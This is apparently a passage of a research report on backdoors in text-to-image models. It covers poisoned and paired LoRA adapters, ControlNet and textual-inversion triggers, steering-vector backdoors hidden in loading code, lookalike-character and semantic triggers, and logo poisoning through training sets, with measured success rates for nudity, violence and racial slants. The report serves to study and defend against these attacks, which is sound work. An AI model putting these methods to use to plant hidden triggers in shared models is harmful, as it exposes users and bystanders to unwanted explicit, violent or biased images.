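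Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with five harmless ones, one after another, and the backdoor still worked in all 100 test images. This suggests that they added the adapters at full strength, because averaging two adapters equally at each step would have left the poisoned one with only about 3% of its original weight. In a separate test, they gave a harmless adapter one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one. The phishing address then appeared in 29% of images, or 75% when the prompt also contained the poisoned adapter's advertised trigger word.

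Some of the backdoors also activated without their trigger. On Civitai's own image generator, the brand logo appeared in 8% to 24% of pictures generated without the trigger, depending on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise. A user would find an occasional nude harder to overlook than an occasional logo, which they might attribute to the training data.

### Two adapters that work only as a pair

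People often load several adapters together, for example one for a character and another for a style. *LoRango* (2026) describes a backdoor that exploits this habit and needs no trigger in the prompt. Each adapter works as advertised on its own, but loading both produces the target content.

To separate the effect of the combination from the effects of its parts, the researchers generate pictures with both adapters, with each one alone and with neither, always from the same prompt and noise. They then compute

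$$I = y_{S+P} - y_S - y_P + y_\varnothing$$

where each $y$ is a numerical description of the output, and $S$ and $P$ are the two adapters. If their effects simply added up, $I$ would be zero, and testing each adapter separately would reveal everything. A denoiser multiplies some of its internal signals together, so $I$ can be large even when each adapter looks harmless alone.

In this attack, adapter $S$ adds a faint pattern to the signals inside several of the denoiser's layers. Adapter $P$ adds two responses that are nearly equal and opposite, so on its own it has little effect. The pattern from $S$ shifts one of the two responses and leaves a remainder of roughly

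$$R \approx u\,\big[\phi(b+\delta)-\phi(b)\big]$$

Here $b$ is the usual input to the responses, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function already in the denoiser, and $u$ carries the change towards the target. The shift $\delta$ depends on how well the pattern matches the one that $P$ responds to. Without $S$, $\delta$ is zero, so the terms in brackets cancel, and it should be close to zero with an adapter from another pair.

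The matched pairs succeeded 97.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL, with 3,000 images per model. When loaded alone, the poisoned adapters produced the target in 2.8% to 4.6% of images, while clean versions never did. A tester who generated a few hundred images with one poisoned adapter would probably see the target several times, though she might not recognise it as a target.

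*LoRango* also reports tests on newer models and compares the pairs with MasqLoRA, which is one adapter with a trigger phrase.

| Model | MasqLoRA | Matched LoRango pair | Images per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 90% | 100% | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 20% | 95% | 20 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 25% | 80% | 20 |

The 80% rate on FLUX.1 comes from only 20 images, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. A competing team measured the low rates for MasqLoRA and may not have adapted it carefully to these models. Still, the low rates suggest that an attack designed for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL needs more than a new file format to work on a transformer.

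The success rate on SDXL stayed at 87% or higher with up to four unrelated adapters added. The pairs also worked without retraining on RealVisXL, a community version of SDXL.

When the researchers limited the attack to a single layer, a CLIP-based measure showed almost no movement towards the target, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used to judge the pictures, still classified 46% as successes. Both measures were high with eight layers, but the single-layer disagreement casts some doubt on how the researchers scored success.

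A hub can't realistically test every combination. Civitai had published roughly 218,000 adapters by January 2025, which makes almost 24 billion possible pairs, although many of these adapters need different base models. If the dog owner uses four adapters, she has only six pairs to try, and she can generate some pictures with her usual combination before she offers it to customers. The attacker also needs her to choose both halves, so two adapters from the same account that come with advice to load them together are worth checking more closely.

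### ControlNet modules and textual-inversion embeddings

A ControlNet is an add-on network that guides a text-to-image model with another picture, such as an outline or a human pose. The dog owner could use a sketch of a sitting dog to generate a picture of her own dog in the same pose. The base checkpoint stays the same, but the ControlNet adds its own signals at every denoising step.

In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put the trigger in the image that guides generation. They pasted their company's logo into the corner of some training images, turned these into outlines and paired the outlines with an explicit picture. After training, the model generated that picture when given an outline with the logo, regardless of the prompt. They counted an output as a success only if a classifier rated it explicit and CLIP scored it as similar to the target.

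They trained on 1,000 images at a time, either faces or everyday objects from the ImageNet collection, and varied the share that they poisoned.

| Training images and model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

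Ten poisoned images were enough for a strong backdoor in three of the four set-ups. Adding more didn't always make the backdoor stronger, and the drop from 98% to 74% for faces is probably due more to chance differences between training runs than to the number of poisoned images.

With the ControlNet at less than 0.4 of its full weight, the explicit picture almost never appeared. The guiding picture must also contain the logo, which the dog owner's own sketch wouldn't. To set off the backdoor by accident, she would have to use a guiding picture that the attacker made or marked, such as a downloaded pose sheet. Searching prompts for suspicious words wouldn't find this backdoor, because no word sets it off.

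A textual-inversion embedding is much smaller, but its single vector can still hold a backdoor. The text encoder adjusts the vector based on the surrounding words, so the same vector can produce a person's likeness in one prompt and something else in another.

*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a backdoor in an embedding for Stable Diffusion to prevent abuse. Suppose somebody publishes an embedding that lets the model draw a particular actor, but doesn't want people to make nude pictures with it. During training, the publisher pairs ordinary prompts for the actor with real photos, and pairs prompts that add a word such as "naked" with a harmless preset picture. Users who later enter such a prompt get the preset picture.

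This method is narrower than the text-encoder censorship by Struppek and colleagues, which affected words for nudity in every prompt. Anyone with photos of the actor can still train a new embedding, and synonyms the publisher didn't think of may get through. An attacker could use the same method in reverse by pairing a harmless word such as "beach" with an explicit picture.

### A backdoor in the loading code

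A file of weights can't produce an image without code that specifies which calculations to perform and in what order. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) showed how a publisher can put a backdoor into that code without changing the learned weights.

The attacker first writes two small sets of prompts that differ only in the target concept, such as violence. The text encoder processes both sets, and the attacker averages the numbers that come out of one of its layers. The difference between the averages, called a steering vector, roughly represents the concept. The altered code then changes the layer's output from $\phi(x)$ to

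$$\phi(x) + T(x)\,s, \qquad s = \lambda\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

Here $s$ is the steering vector, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the averages with and without the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The detector $T(x)$ is nearly 1 if the prompt contains the trigger's token and nearly 0 otherwise. Because the code adds the vector and keeps the rest of the layer's output, the picture can keep much of the scene the user described.

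Without the trigger, the model performs the same calculation as before, so ordinary pictures don't change at all.

Briglia and colleagues put the code into the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, with nudity and violence as targets. They also altered Qwen3-VL, the kind of model that Krea 2 uses as its text encoder, to refuse harmless questions when the trigger appeared, and it did so every time on two sets of questions. The same kind of code would therefore be compatible with Krea 2, but refusals in a conversation are weak evidence of what the pictures would look like.

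The publisher has to get the user to run this code. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download a model's own code along with its weights and run it if the user allows remote code. Several well-known models, including some from Microsoft and Salesforce, require this permission, so granting it feels routine. A package on GitHub that promises faster image generation could deliver the same code. A user who loads Stable Diffusion with the standard code in an official library isn't exposed to this attack, even if the weights come from a stranger.

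The added code only does arithmetic, so a malware scanner that looks for dangerous commands would find none. Safetensors doesn't help either, since it covers only the weight file.

#### Why fine-tuning the weights doesn't reach it

If the dog owner fine-tunes such a model on her five photos, the training program adjusts only the numbers marked as trainable. The detector has none, and the steering vector is stored in a buffer, a block of values that training skips. Fine-tuning therefore leaves both unchanged, even if she trains the text encoder as well as the denoiser. Briglia and colleagues make the same point about the detector.

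The picture could still change, because her training alters other layers that process the shifted embedding. If the trigger were in her captions, the model would learn to draw her dog despite the shift. Otherwise, training on her five photos wouldn't specifically correct for the shift, and any weakening of its effect would be a side effect. The design therefore guarantees that the mechanism survives, but some triggered pictures may no longer show the target.

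Whether the backdoor spreads also depends on what she shares afterwards. If she uploads the full model with its code, the next user gets the backdoor too. If she uploads only a LoRA, or if someone loads her weights with clean code, nothing detects the trigger or adds the steering vector.

Replacing the code is therefore a better remedy than more training. If the model is standard, she can remove this backdoor completely by loading the weights with the official library, though a second one in the weights would remain. She can't do this if the model has a custom design that no official library supports, or if the download is an exported graph, a single file that contains both the weights and the calculations. In those cases, someone has to inspect the calculations.

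## Triggers and the chance that an innocent user sets one off

The dog owner could use a backdoored checkpoint for years without seeing the target content, as long as she never types the trigger. Researchers have tried different kinds of trigger, and some are much more likely than others to appear in an innocent prompt.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Who would type it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible or lookalike character | A zero-width space, a Cyrillic "o" | Almost nobody |
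| Rare string | "[V]" | Users who follow a personalization tutorial |
| Ordinary phrase | "beautiful car" | Anyone who wants a picture of one |
| Sentence structure | "My bag on the table fell onto ground" | People who write sentences in exactly this order |
| Meaning | A cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, in any wording | Anyone who wants that scene |

The zero-width space that Zhai and colleagues used as a trigger is invisible, and users almost never type one. Hidden characters sometimes get into a prompt when a user copies text from a web page, and someone who switches between Russian and English keyboards may leave a Cyrillic letter in an English word. An attacker who relied on such accidents would have very few victims.

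Alternatively, Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a malicious prompt tool that inserts the character. Existing tools such as Dallelist improve a prompt by suggesting different or additional words, and a malicious one could also replace a Latin letter with its Cyrillic lookalike. The victim would then have to use both the attacker's checkpoint and the attacker's tool, which few people would do by chance. Sample prompts containing the character could reach more of the model's users if they appeared on its own page, but users would have to paste a prompt rather than retype it to include the character.

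If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, innocent users will type it by chance, so the attacker doesn't need an accomplice to enter it. Huang and colleagues found that "beautiful car" worked as well as an odd string. But if the phrase is more common, more users will see the target content and someone will complain sooner.

### When parts of a phrase are enough

Common words in a trigger also cause leakage, meaning that the backdoor activates without the full trigger. Zhai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to add a patch to the picture when a prompt contained the phrase "I love diffusion", which the tokenizer splits into the four common tokens "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". At first, the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of the words.

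A likely reason is that the training data didn't indicate which part of the phrase mattered. The whole phrase always came with the patch, and few clean captions would have contained any part of it, so the model could reduce its loss by reacting to a single word.

Zhai and colleagues then added fragments of the phrase, or the whole phrase in the wrong position, to clean captions and trained the model to behave normally on them. In their sample pictures, only the complete phrase at the beginning of a prompt still produced the patch. They give no rates, so it is unclear how often a fragment still set off the backdoor.

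A leaky trigger affects more people than its wording suggests. Hardly anyone writes "I love diffusion" in a prompt, but many people write "love", and they can set off the backdoor and expose it. The repaired version is harder to detect, but it requires the prompt to open with words that almost no user would choose.

### Grammar and meaning as triggers

The slightly broken sentence "This cat in the yard chased after butterfly" serves as a trigger in two quite different attacks.

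*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Trigger without Trace*, describes IBA, an attack in which a prompt's grammar activates the backdoor. The trigger is a sequence of word types: determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. "My bag on the table fell onto ground" fits this pattern, so it activates the backdoor. The researchers retrained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to give such sentences the embedding of a target prompt, for example one about the Eiffel Tower at midnight. Across four targets, with 100 test prompts each, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

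Small changes to the trigger keep this backdoor from activating. When the researchers swapped, added or deleted words, the model drew normal pictures, because they had trained it on such altered sentences as clean examples. Even using correct English may avoid the trigger, since "chased after a butterfly" has one more word than the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues chose the structure of their trigger sentences because, among those that gave readable sentences, it was the rarest in DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. People mostly describe images with strings of nouns and few verbs. Zhang and colleagues say that their triggers closely resemble what real users write, but a sentence can look innocent even if almost nobody types it. The structure may be more common among users of newer models, which handle full sentences better, but checking that would require a collection of recent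 prompts.

The second attack, SemBD, is triggered by the meaning of the same sentence. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the trigger as a scene with a subject, an action, an object and a place. "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" activates SemBD, but it should have no effect in a model with IBA because the word order is different.

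Like EvilEdit, SemBD changes the key and value matrices in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. It does so with several wordings of one scene instead of a single phrase. This works because the text encoder gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. If two embeddings $c$ and $c'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their keys satisfy

$$\lVert W_k c - W_k c'\rVert \le \varepsilon\,\lVert W_k\rVert$$

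where $W_k$ is the edited key matrix, and the same holds for the values. An edit that sends one wording to the target therefore tends to send its close paraphrases there as well. The researchers used 11 wordings for the edit and tested 100 new ones written by GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The attack succeeded every time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL it averaged 99.8% over six runs with different random seeds.

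Another of their triggers is a dog chasing a ball in a park, which the dog owner could easily ask for. This trigger also worked every time on both models.

SemBD's developers also tested IBA, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, and measured a success rate of only 66.2%. The attack badly damaged the model, raising its FID on ordinary prompts from 24.49 to 48.70. Different training settings might explain why these results are worse than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose FID rose to 59.8 when half of their training sentences contained the trigger. The model version is unlikely to be the reason, because 1.4 and 1.5 share the text encoder that IBA attacks.

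#### Near misses

The inequality above depends on the distance between two embeddings, whatever the sentences mean, so a prompt that leaves out the cat can still be close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues used 100 prompts of each kind to measure how often this happened.

| What the prompt describes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| The scene without the cat | 7.0% | 37.8% |
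| The scene without the chase | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| The scene without the butterfly | 3.0% | 0% |
| The scene without the yard | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| A similar scene, such as a dog chasing a butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Something unrelated | 0% | 0% |

These rates are for models already trained, as in BadT2I, to behave normally on fragments of the trigger. Without that training, incomplete prompts activated the backdoor about 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. With it, the rates fell to 3% and 6%, but these were apparently measured on the same kind of fragments used in training, an easier test than the full sentences in the table.

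One of the prompts without the cat describes a small butterfly flying off in a yard. People probably ask for butterflies in gardens far more often than for the full chase scene. Suppose one prompt in a million describes the full scene and one in 20,000 describes only the butterfly in the garden. At SDXL's rate of 37.8%, the backdoor would activate by accident about 19 times for every time a prompt matched the intended trigger. It would reach many more users than its publisher planned, and users would discover it sooner.

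### How often a user would meet the trigger

None of these experiments measured how often real users type the triggers, so the numbers in this calculation are invented. If a phrase occurs in a share $q$ of all prompts, a user who writes $n$ prompts meets it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a trigger phrase appears in one of every 10,000 prompts, a user who writes 1,000 prompts has a chance of $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%, of typing it at least once. The backdoor also has to work when she types the phrase. If it succeeds 65.8% of the time, as BadT2I's swap of dogs for cats did, her chance of seeing the target content falls to 6.4%.

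A publisher can reach many people even when each user has a small chance of setting off the backdoor. The table assumes 10,000 users who each enter 1,000 prompts, and a backdoor that always works when triggered.

| Prompts that contain the trigger | Chance for one user | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Nearly all |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | About 10 |
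| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | Probably none |

If each affected user has a 1% chance of posting the strange picture together with its prompt, 950 affected users are almost certain to produce at least one such post. With ten affected users, the chance is only about 10%. A publisher who wants to stay hidden therefore has to keep the number of affected users small. Anyone with the same checkpoint could easily check the post by entering the prompt, which would usually produce the target content again.

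An attacker can make a trigger rarer by requiring two ordinary words in the same prompt, as Naseh and colleagues do. If each word occurs in one prompt in 100 and the two are unrelated, they occur together in one prompt in 10,000.

The formula assumes that every prompt is drawn independently from the same pool, but people reuse phrases. If one user in 1,000 puts a certain phrase into a tenth of her prompts and nobody else uses it, the phrase still occurs in one prompt in 10,000 overall. However, only about 10 of the 10,000 users would meet it, instead of 950. Those ten would see the target content repeatedly, which makes a complaint more likely.

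The phrase "beautiful lawn" may be rare across all prompts but quite common among people who make pet portraits. An attacker who advertises a checkpoint for pets can therefore choose a trigger that its users are likely to type. A low overall frequency doesn't mean that those users are unlikely to set off the trigger.

### When the trigger is the user's own identifier

A publisher who uses an identifier as the trigger can make a good guess at which one the user will choose, because many people copy theirs from a tutorial. Hugging Face's guide to DreamBooth, for example, uses "sks dog". If the guess is right, the user will type the trigger in nearly every prompt, so the calculation above hardly matters.

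However, she will also put it in the caption of every training photo, so her fine-tuning works against the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues tried something similar with their landscape patch, fine-tuning the model on normal pictures with the trigger in some of the captions. The backdoor quickly disappeared when the trigger was at the start of those captions, where it had been during the attack, and weakened more slowly when the trigger was at random positions.

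That test used thousands of varied pictures and a patch in the corner, so five photos might not remove a politician's face as thoroughly. Still, a trigger that matches her identifier is probably less dangerous than it first appears. An ordinary phrase that never appears in her captions is worse, because her training does nothing specific to correct it. Before training, she can enter her chosen identifier in the downloaded model and see what it draws.

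### An attack without a trigger

Jang, Choi and colleagues made models add a brand logo to their pictures without any trigger in the prompt (*Silent Branding Attack*). The attacker publishes a set of training images instead of a checkpoint. An automatic program paints the logo into the images where it looks natural, such as on a backpack, and leaves the captions unchanged. When a user downloads the set and fine-tunes her model on it to improve it, the model puts the logo on things she asks it to draw.

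The attack works because the logo recurs in the training images but no caption mentions it. Reproducing the logo still lowers the training loss, and since no particular word accounts for it, the model learns to add it regardless of the prompt. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that didn't describe it. The toy then appeared in every picture the model generated, including a campfire scene.

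Logos appeared less reliably. The table gives the share of SDXL's pictures that contained the logo, averaged over eight invented logos. The two sets of training images were a general collection of high-quality pictures and a set of tarot cards for learning a style.

| Training images with the logo | General collection | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

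When every training image contained the logo, FLUX.1 also learned to reproduce it. The logo appeared in 24% of pictures after training on the general collection and 34% after training on the tarot cards. In a survey, people who looked through poisoned and original training images rarely noticed the manipulation.

Jang and colleagues also tested versions with a trigger, which needed far fewer doctored images. When they tied the logo to the phrase "4K, high quality", poisoning 5% of the general collection put the logo in 45.5% of pictures, about the same rate as poisoning the whole collection without a trigger. Many users add such a phrase to most of their prompts, so it would be a poor trigger for pornography, which they would report within hours. A small logo can appear that often without causing alarm. An attacker therefore needs a rarer trigger for more shocking content.

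#### Whether it is still a backdoor

The version without a trigger isn't a backdoor in this report's sense, because the behaviour doesn't depend on anything in the prompt. Struppek and colleagues make the same distinction, treating backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, in which a predefined trigger activates the hidden behaviour.

Jang and colleagues distinguish the two by how the attacker gets in. They say that backdoor attacks need direct access to the model's weights or to the software that runs it, while data poisoning changes only the training images. But in their own "4K, high quality" version, poisoned images gave the model a behaviour that depends on a trigger, which shows why this is a poor definition. They also use the heading "Backdoor attack effectiveness" for the results of the version without a trigger.

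If every possible prompt counted as a trigger, any behavior a model learns from its training data would count as a backdoor.

Without a trigger, the user doesn't need to type anything unusual to be affected, so the fifth premise is unnecessary. She also doesn't need to guess a secret phrase to find the problem, because if she compared a few dozen ordinary pictures, she would probably see the same logo several times. Jang and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the method for hate symbols, though they tested only logos. The dog owner is safe from this attack if she starts from a clean checkpoint and trains only on her own five photos. If the publisher had trained the checkpoint on doctored images, it would pass the logo on to her.

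## What political and explicit content has been produced in experiments

If a user types the trigger, whether the resulting image does any harm depends on what the publisher trained the model to draw. In experiments, researchers have mostly trained their models to draw harmless things. Papers on these backdoors warn about presidents and pornography, but many of the success rates they report are for producing cats, zebras and small patches.

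Huang and colleagues describe two hypothetical scenarios. In one, a picture of a pet includes a naked person, and in the other, a company's advertising pictures show only Black miners. But in their experiments, all 15 targets with a measured success rate were objects, toys or animals.

In one experiment, a backdoored model produced pictures of a real politician. With "young people" as the trigger, it generated images with Donald Trump's face, including one on the moon. The paper presents these as an example of political risk and gives no success rate. They are evidence that the attack can work with a very famous face, but a few samples are not enough to tell how often it does.

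### Whether success with a dog carries over

Nothing in the method limits it to pets, but images of a politician or a naked person could be harder to produce than images of a dog, because the base model may have learned less about the target and the picture may have to be more exact.

A generated dog only has to look roughly like a dog, but a backdoor meant to embarrass someone with pictures of a senator works only if viewers recognise the senator. Huang and colleagues' CLIP test distinguishes only broad classes, so it would count any face as a success. Measuring a meaningful success rate for a named politician would require repeating the experiment with a face-recognition program or human judges.

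Explicit content may be hard for an attacker to produce if the model saw too little of it in training. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0. A textual-inversion attack can only use what the frozen denoiser can already generate, so it might do poorly on such a model. Attacks that train more weights can add the missing content, as Lapid and Dubin's poisoned ControlNet did on Stable Diffusion 2. However, Lapid and Dubin planted one fixed picture, which is easier to learn than nudity in many different scenes.

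Some papers claim that the target can be anything. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that an attacker could choose a sexually explicit or violent image, or a medical scan with the signs of disease left out. But the targets in its main experiments were three detailed pictures (of fruit, mammals and vehicles), a chessboard and a plain yellow square. The triggers were everyday words, such as "hand" in "an image of a banana and a hand".

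The researchers fine-tuned each model on three ordinary pictures and ten copies of the target image, slightly altered so that CLIP would match them to the triggered prompt. The table gives the range of success rates over three prompts, with ten images per prompt.

| Target | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chessboard | 90–100% | 80–100% | 70% |
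| Plain yellow | 60–70% | 40–70% | 50–60% |

An explicit photograph has a lot of detail, so on this pattern it should be easier to plant than a yellow square. However, Dai and colleagues counted an image as a success if CLIP rated it closer to the target than to a normal picture for the prompt, so an image could pass without looking much like the target. They acknowledge that the models didn't reproduce the detailed pictures exactly. They also asked five people to rate the images, but a high score for the attack meant that the image was unrelated to the prompt, so a picture that matched neither the prompt nor the target would have scored well.

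The paper is decent evidence that a few pictures can disrupt a newer model such as FLUX.1 when a common word appears in the prompt. It provides little evidence about whether the result would be recognisable pornography.

### Political and social slants

A publisher can make a model produce political content without depicting a famous person. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that change only details the prompt leaves open. For example, a request for a president writing a letter produces an image of a bald president in a red tie writing a letter.

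Each of their backdoors activates when two ordinary words appear in the same prompt. The researchers had GPT-4 write prompts that included the trigger words and the slant, used Midjourney to generate pictures from them, and then deleted the slant from the captions. For example, a picture of a bald president in a red tie might be captioned only "president writing a speech", so the model learned to add the baldness and the red tie without being prompted. They used 400 such pictures, along with 400 ordinary ones for each trigger word on its own, so that one word alone wouldn't activate the backdoor.

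The researchers had to generate the pictures because the web has so few. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, has 1,005 captions containing both "president" and "writing", and the researchers found only one whose image showed a bald president in a red tie.

To test each backdoor, the researchers generated 6,000 images from 300 varied prompts. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check each image for the slant.

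| Trigger words | Slant | Model | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 18.2% | 80.8% |
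| Einstein, writing | Top hat | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 6.9% | 47.4% |

The clean rates matter because a model without a backdoor also produces the targeted traits some of the time. The paper's abstract reports a four- to eightfold increase, which is roughly right for five of the six cases. In the sixth, the old Chinese person, the clean model already drew old people 44% of the time, and the backdoor raised that rate by a factor of only 1.6.

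LLaVA seems reliable enough as a judge. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers on 97.6% of 500 pictures from the skin-colour backdoor and 90.4% of 500 pictures from the top-hat backdoor. The success rates are also more believable because they come from varied prompts rather than a single repeated one. The skin-colour backdoor succeeded every time when the only prompt was "a photo of a doctor reading a book", but 80.8% of the time on the varied prompts.

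Naseh and colleagues classify images of a bald president and of a president in front of a yellow wall as political content, but neither shows a particular politician, party or message. They showed that a publisher can control a president's appearance or the background. The same method would plausibly work for a party symbol on the wall, since that is also a visual detail the prompt leaves open, but they didn't measure this.

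The experiments also tested a backdoor of nearly the same kind as the one in Huang and colleagues' story about the miners. It gave doctors dark skin when they were shown reading, and it worked four times out of five. The company in that story would get pictures with a strong racial slant and might struggle to explain them, even if a few showed people of other races.

Some of the slants also appeared when a prompt contained only part of the trigger. The backdoor was supposed to need both "professor" and "cinematic", but "professor" alone raised the share of women from 14.7% to 59.7%.

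#### What it costs

About four in five Midjourney images matched their captions well enough to use, so 400 usable images required about 500 attempts. At two to three cents each, the attempts cost $10 to $15, and generating the prompts with GPT-4 cost another $2.80. The USENIX Security version of *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of an attack at $10 to $15. The experiments involved over 200,000 generated images and hundreds of fine-tuned models.

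The itemised cost in the 2024 version leaves out GPU time for fine-tuning and any cost of the ordinary pictures. A hobbyist could afford the total even if these doubled or tripled it.

### Nudity and violence

The best measurements of explicit content come from Briglia and colleagues. Their backdoor is in a model's loading code and pushes the prompt's representation towards a chosen concept. They tested it with nudity and violence on three models, using harmless prompts and a Cyrillic "o" in the word "of" as the trigger.

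The researchers asked InstructBLIP, another model that answers questions about pictures, whether each image contained nudity or violence. The table gives the share of "yes" answers when the trigger was present. The everyday captions come from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The others are harmless versions of prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a study of ways to get explicit pictures past a model's safeguards.

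| Model | Nudity, everyday captions | Nudity, MMA prompts | Violence, everyday captions | Violence, MMA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 19.3% | 68.0% | 27.0% | 78.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.9% | 71.9% | 52.4% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 90.5% | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.6% |

Without the trigger, less than 1% of images from the everyday captions contained nudity, and almost none contained violence. With the MMA prompts, up to 7.8% of images contained nudity even without the trigger, so these prompts may not be entirely neutral. The everyday captions better indicate what the dog owner would see, and there were 10,481 of them, so chance hardly affects their rates.

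The attack adds no pictures to the model and doesn't change its learned weights, so all three models must already have been able to draw nudity and violence. This includes Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose predecessor was trained on filtered data. The result removes much of the doubt about whether a base model has seen enough explicit content. It doesn't prove that personalization with six photos would work as well, because that attack must itself locate the concept in the model.

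It is less clear why FLUX.1 was the easiest to manipulate. Briglia and colleagues suggest that the T5 text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 strengthen the effect, whereas Stable Diffusion 2.1 has only a CLIP encoder. Filtering sexual images out of version 2.1's training data could also explain why nudity was rarer there, but not why violence was nearly as rare.

InstructBLIP gave one-word answers, and a "yes" to nudity could mean anything from a bare-chested swimmer to pornography, so the rates don't show how explicit the images were. The researchers also ran NudeNet, a detector for exposed body parts, which is more specific but has its own errors.

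Huang and colleagues describe a pet owner who gets an unwanted nude image. This could plausibly happen with such a model if she ran the publisher's own code and the trigger were an ordinary word. Briglia and colleagues used an ordinary word, "image", as the trigger in their experiments on answering questions about pictures.

### Which kind would go unnoticed

If the dog owner expects a lawn and gets a naked person, she sees the problem immediately. She can delete the picture, complain to the hub and tell other users which prompt produced it. Many image services also run every picture through automatic filters that can detect explicit content.

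A biased picture still fits its prompt, so the user has no reason to complain. In experiments by Naseh and colleagues, CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt, were within 0.1 of the clean model's for prompts with both trigger words. Typical scores were around 20. The researchers take this as a sign that users wouldn't notice the bias, assuming that people mainly check whether a picture contains what they asked for. That seems reasonable for someone who generates one picture of a doctor, since a clean model also draws a dark-skinned doctor about one time in five.

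The claim that users won't notice the slant is less convincing for someone who generates ten images. On average, eight would have the slant, compared with about two from a clean model. A user who happened to look at skin colour would probably see the pattern, but she would have to know what a clean model produces to recognise it as unusual. Naseh and colleagues expect an attacker to aim for a moderate rate so that users are less likely to notice. They didn't test whether ordinary users noticed the slant.

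The researchers leave the effect of slanted pictures on people's beliefs to future work. They cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions, but those assistants produced text, so the results may not apply to pictures. A person who sees a thousand flattering pictures of one candidate might be influenced a little or not at all.

A backdoor that produces explicit images can cause harm with a single picture, but it is likely to be found soon after. One that produces political content might go undetected for years and still have very little effect.

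### Who is harmed

Unwanted content harms the user if she sees it, and harms her more seriously if other people blame her for it. She can prevent the blame by checking each picture before she shows it to anyone, but a pet-portrait website may send pictures straight to customers without anyone checking them.

In that case the audience is harmed as well. Dai and colleagues give two examples: an image model for children's lessons that produces violent pictures, and a hospital model that leaves out signs of disease. The second is more serious than embarrassment because a doctor might act on the picture. When images carry a political slant, the audience may be the main victim, since the user gets what she asked for and passes it on in good faith.

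Fake images could harm people who never agreed to be depicted. A compromising scene could damage a politician's reputation, and an explicit image could do lasting harm to a private individual. The experiments above did not go that far. Huang and colleagues showed a real face without nudity, and Briglia and colleagues targeted nudity in general rather than a particular person. An attacker who wanted such a picture could also make and post it himself, which is simpler than hiding it in a model and waiting for a stranger to type the right words.

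A model that always depicted Chinese people as old would spread a stereotype that can harm people who aren't in any picture. The clean SDXL already showed some of this bias. Naseh and colleagues point out that the same method could make pictures of some professions more representative, though users would still not know that somebody had made that choice for them.

### Explicit pictures that no attacker planted

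A model can start drawing nudes after a user fine-tunes it even if the publisher didn't plant a backdoor. Developers often train a model to stop drawing nudity, and further training on harmless pictures can undo that.

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) applied ESD, a method for removing a concept from a model, and then fine-tuned the model on up to 848 Pokémon pictures, none of which was explicit.

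| How they removed nudity | How they fine-tuned | Unsafe images before | Unsafe images after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | All weights | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| All weights | LoRA | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% | 20.0% |

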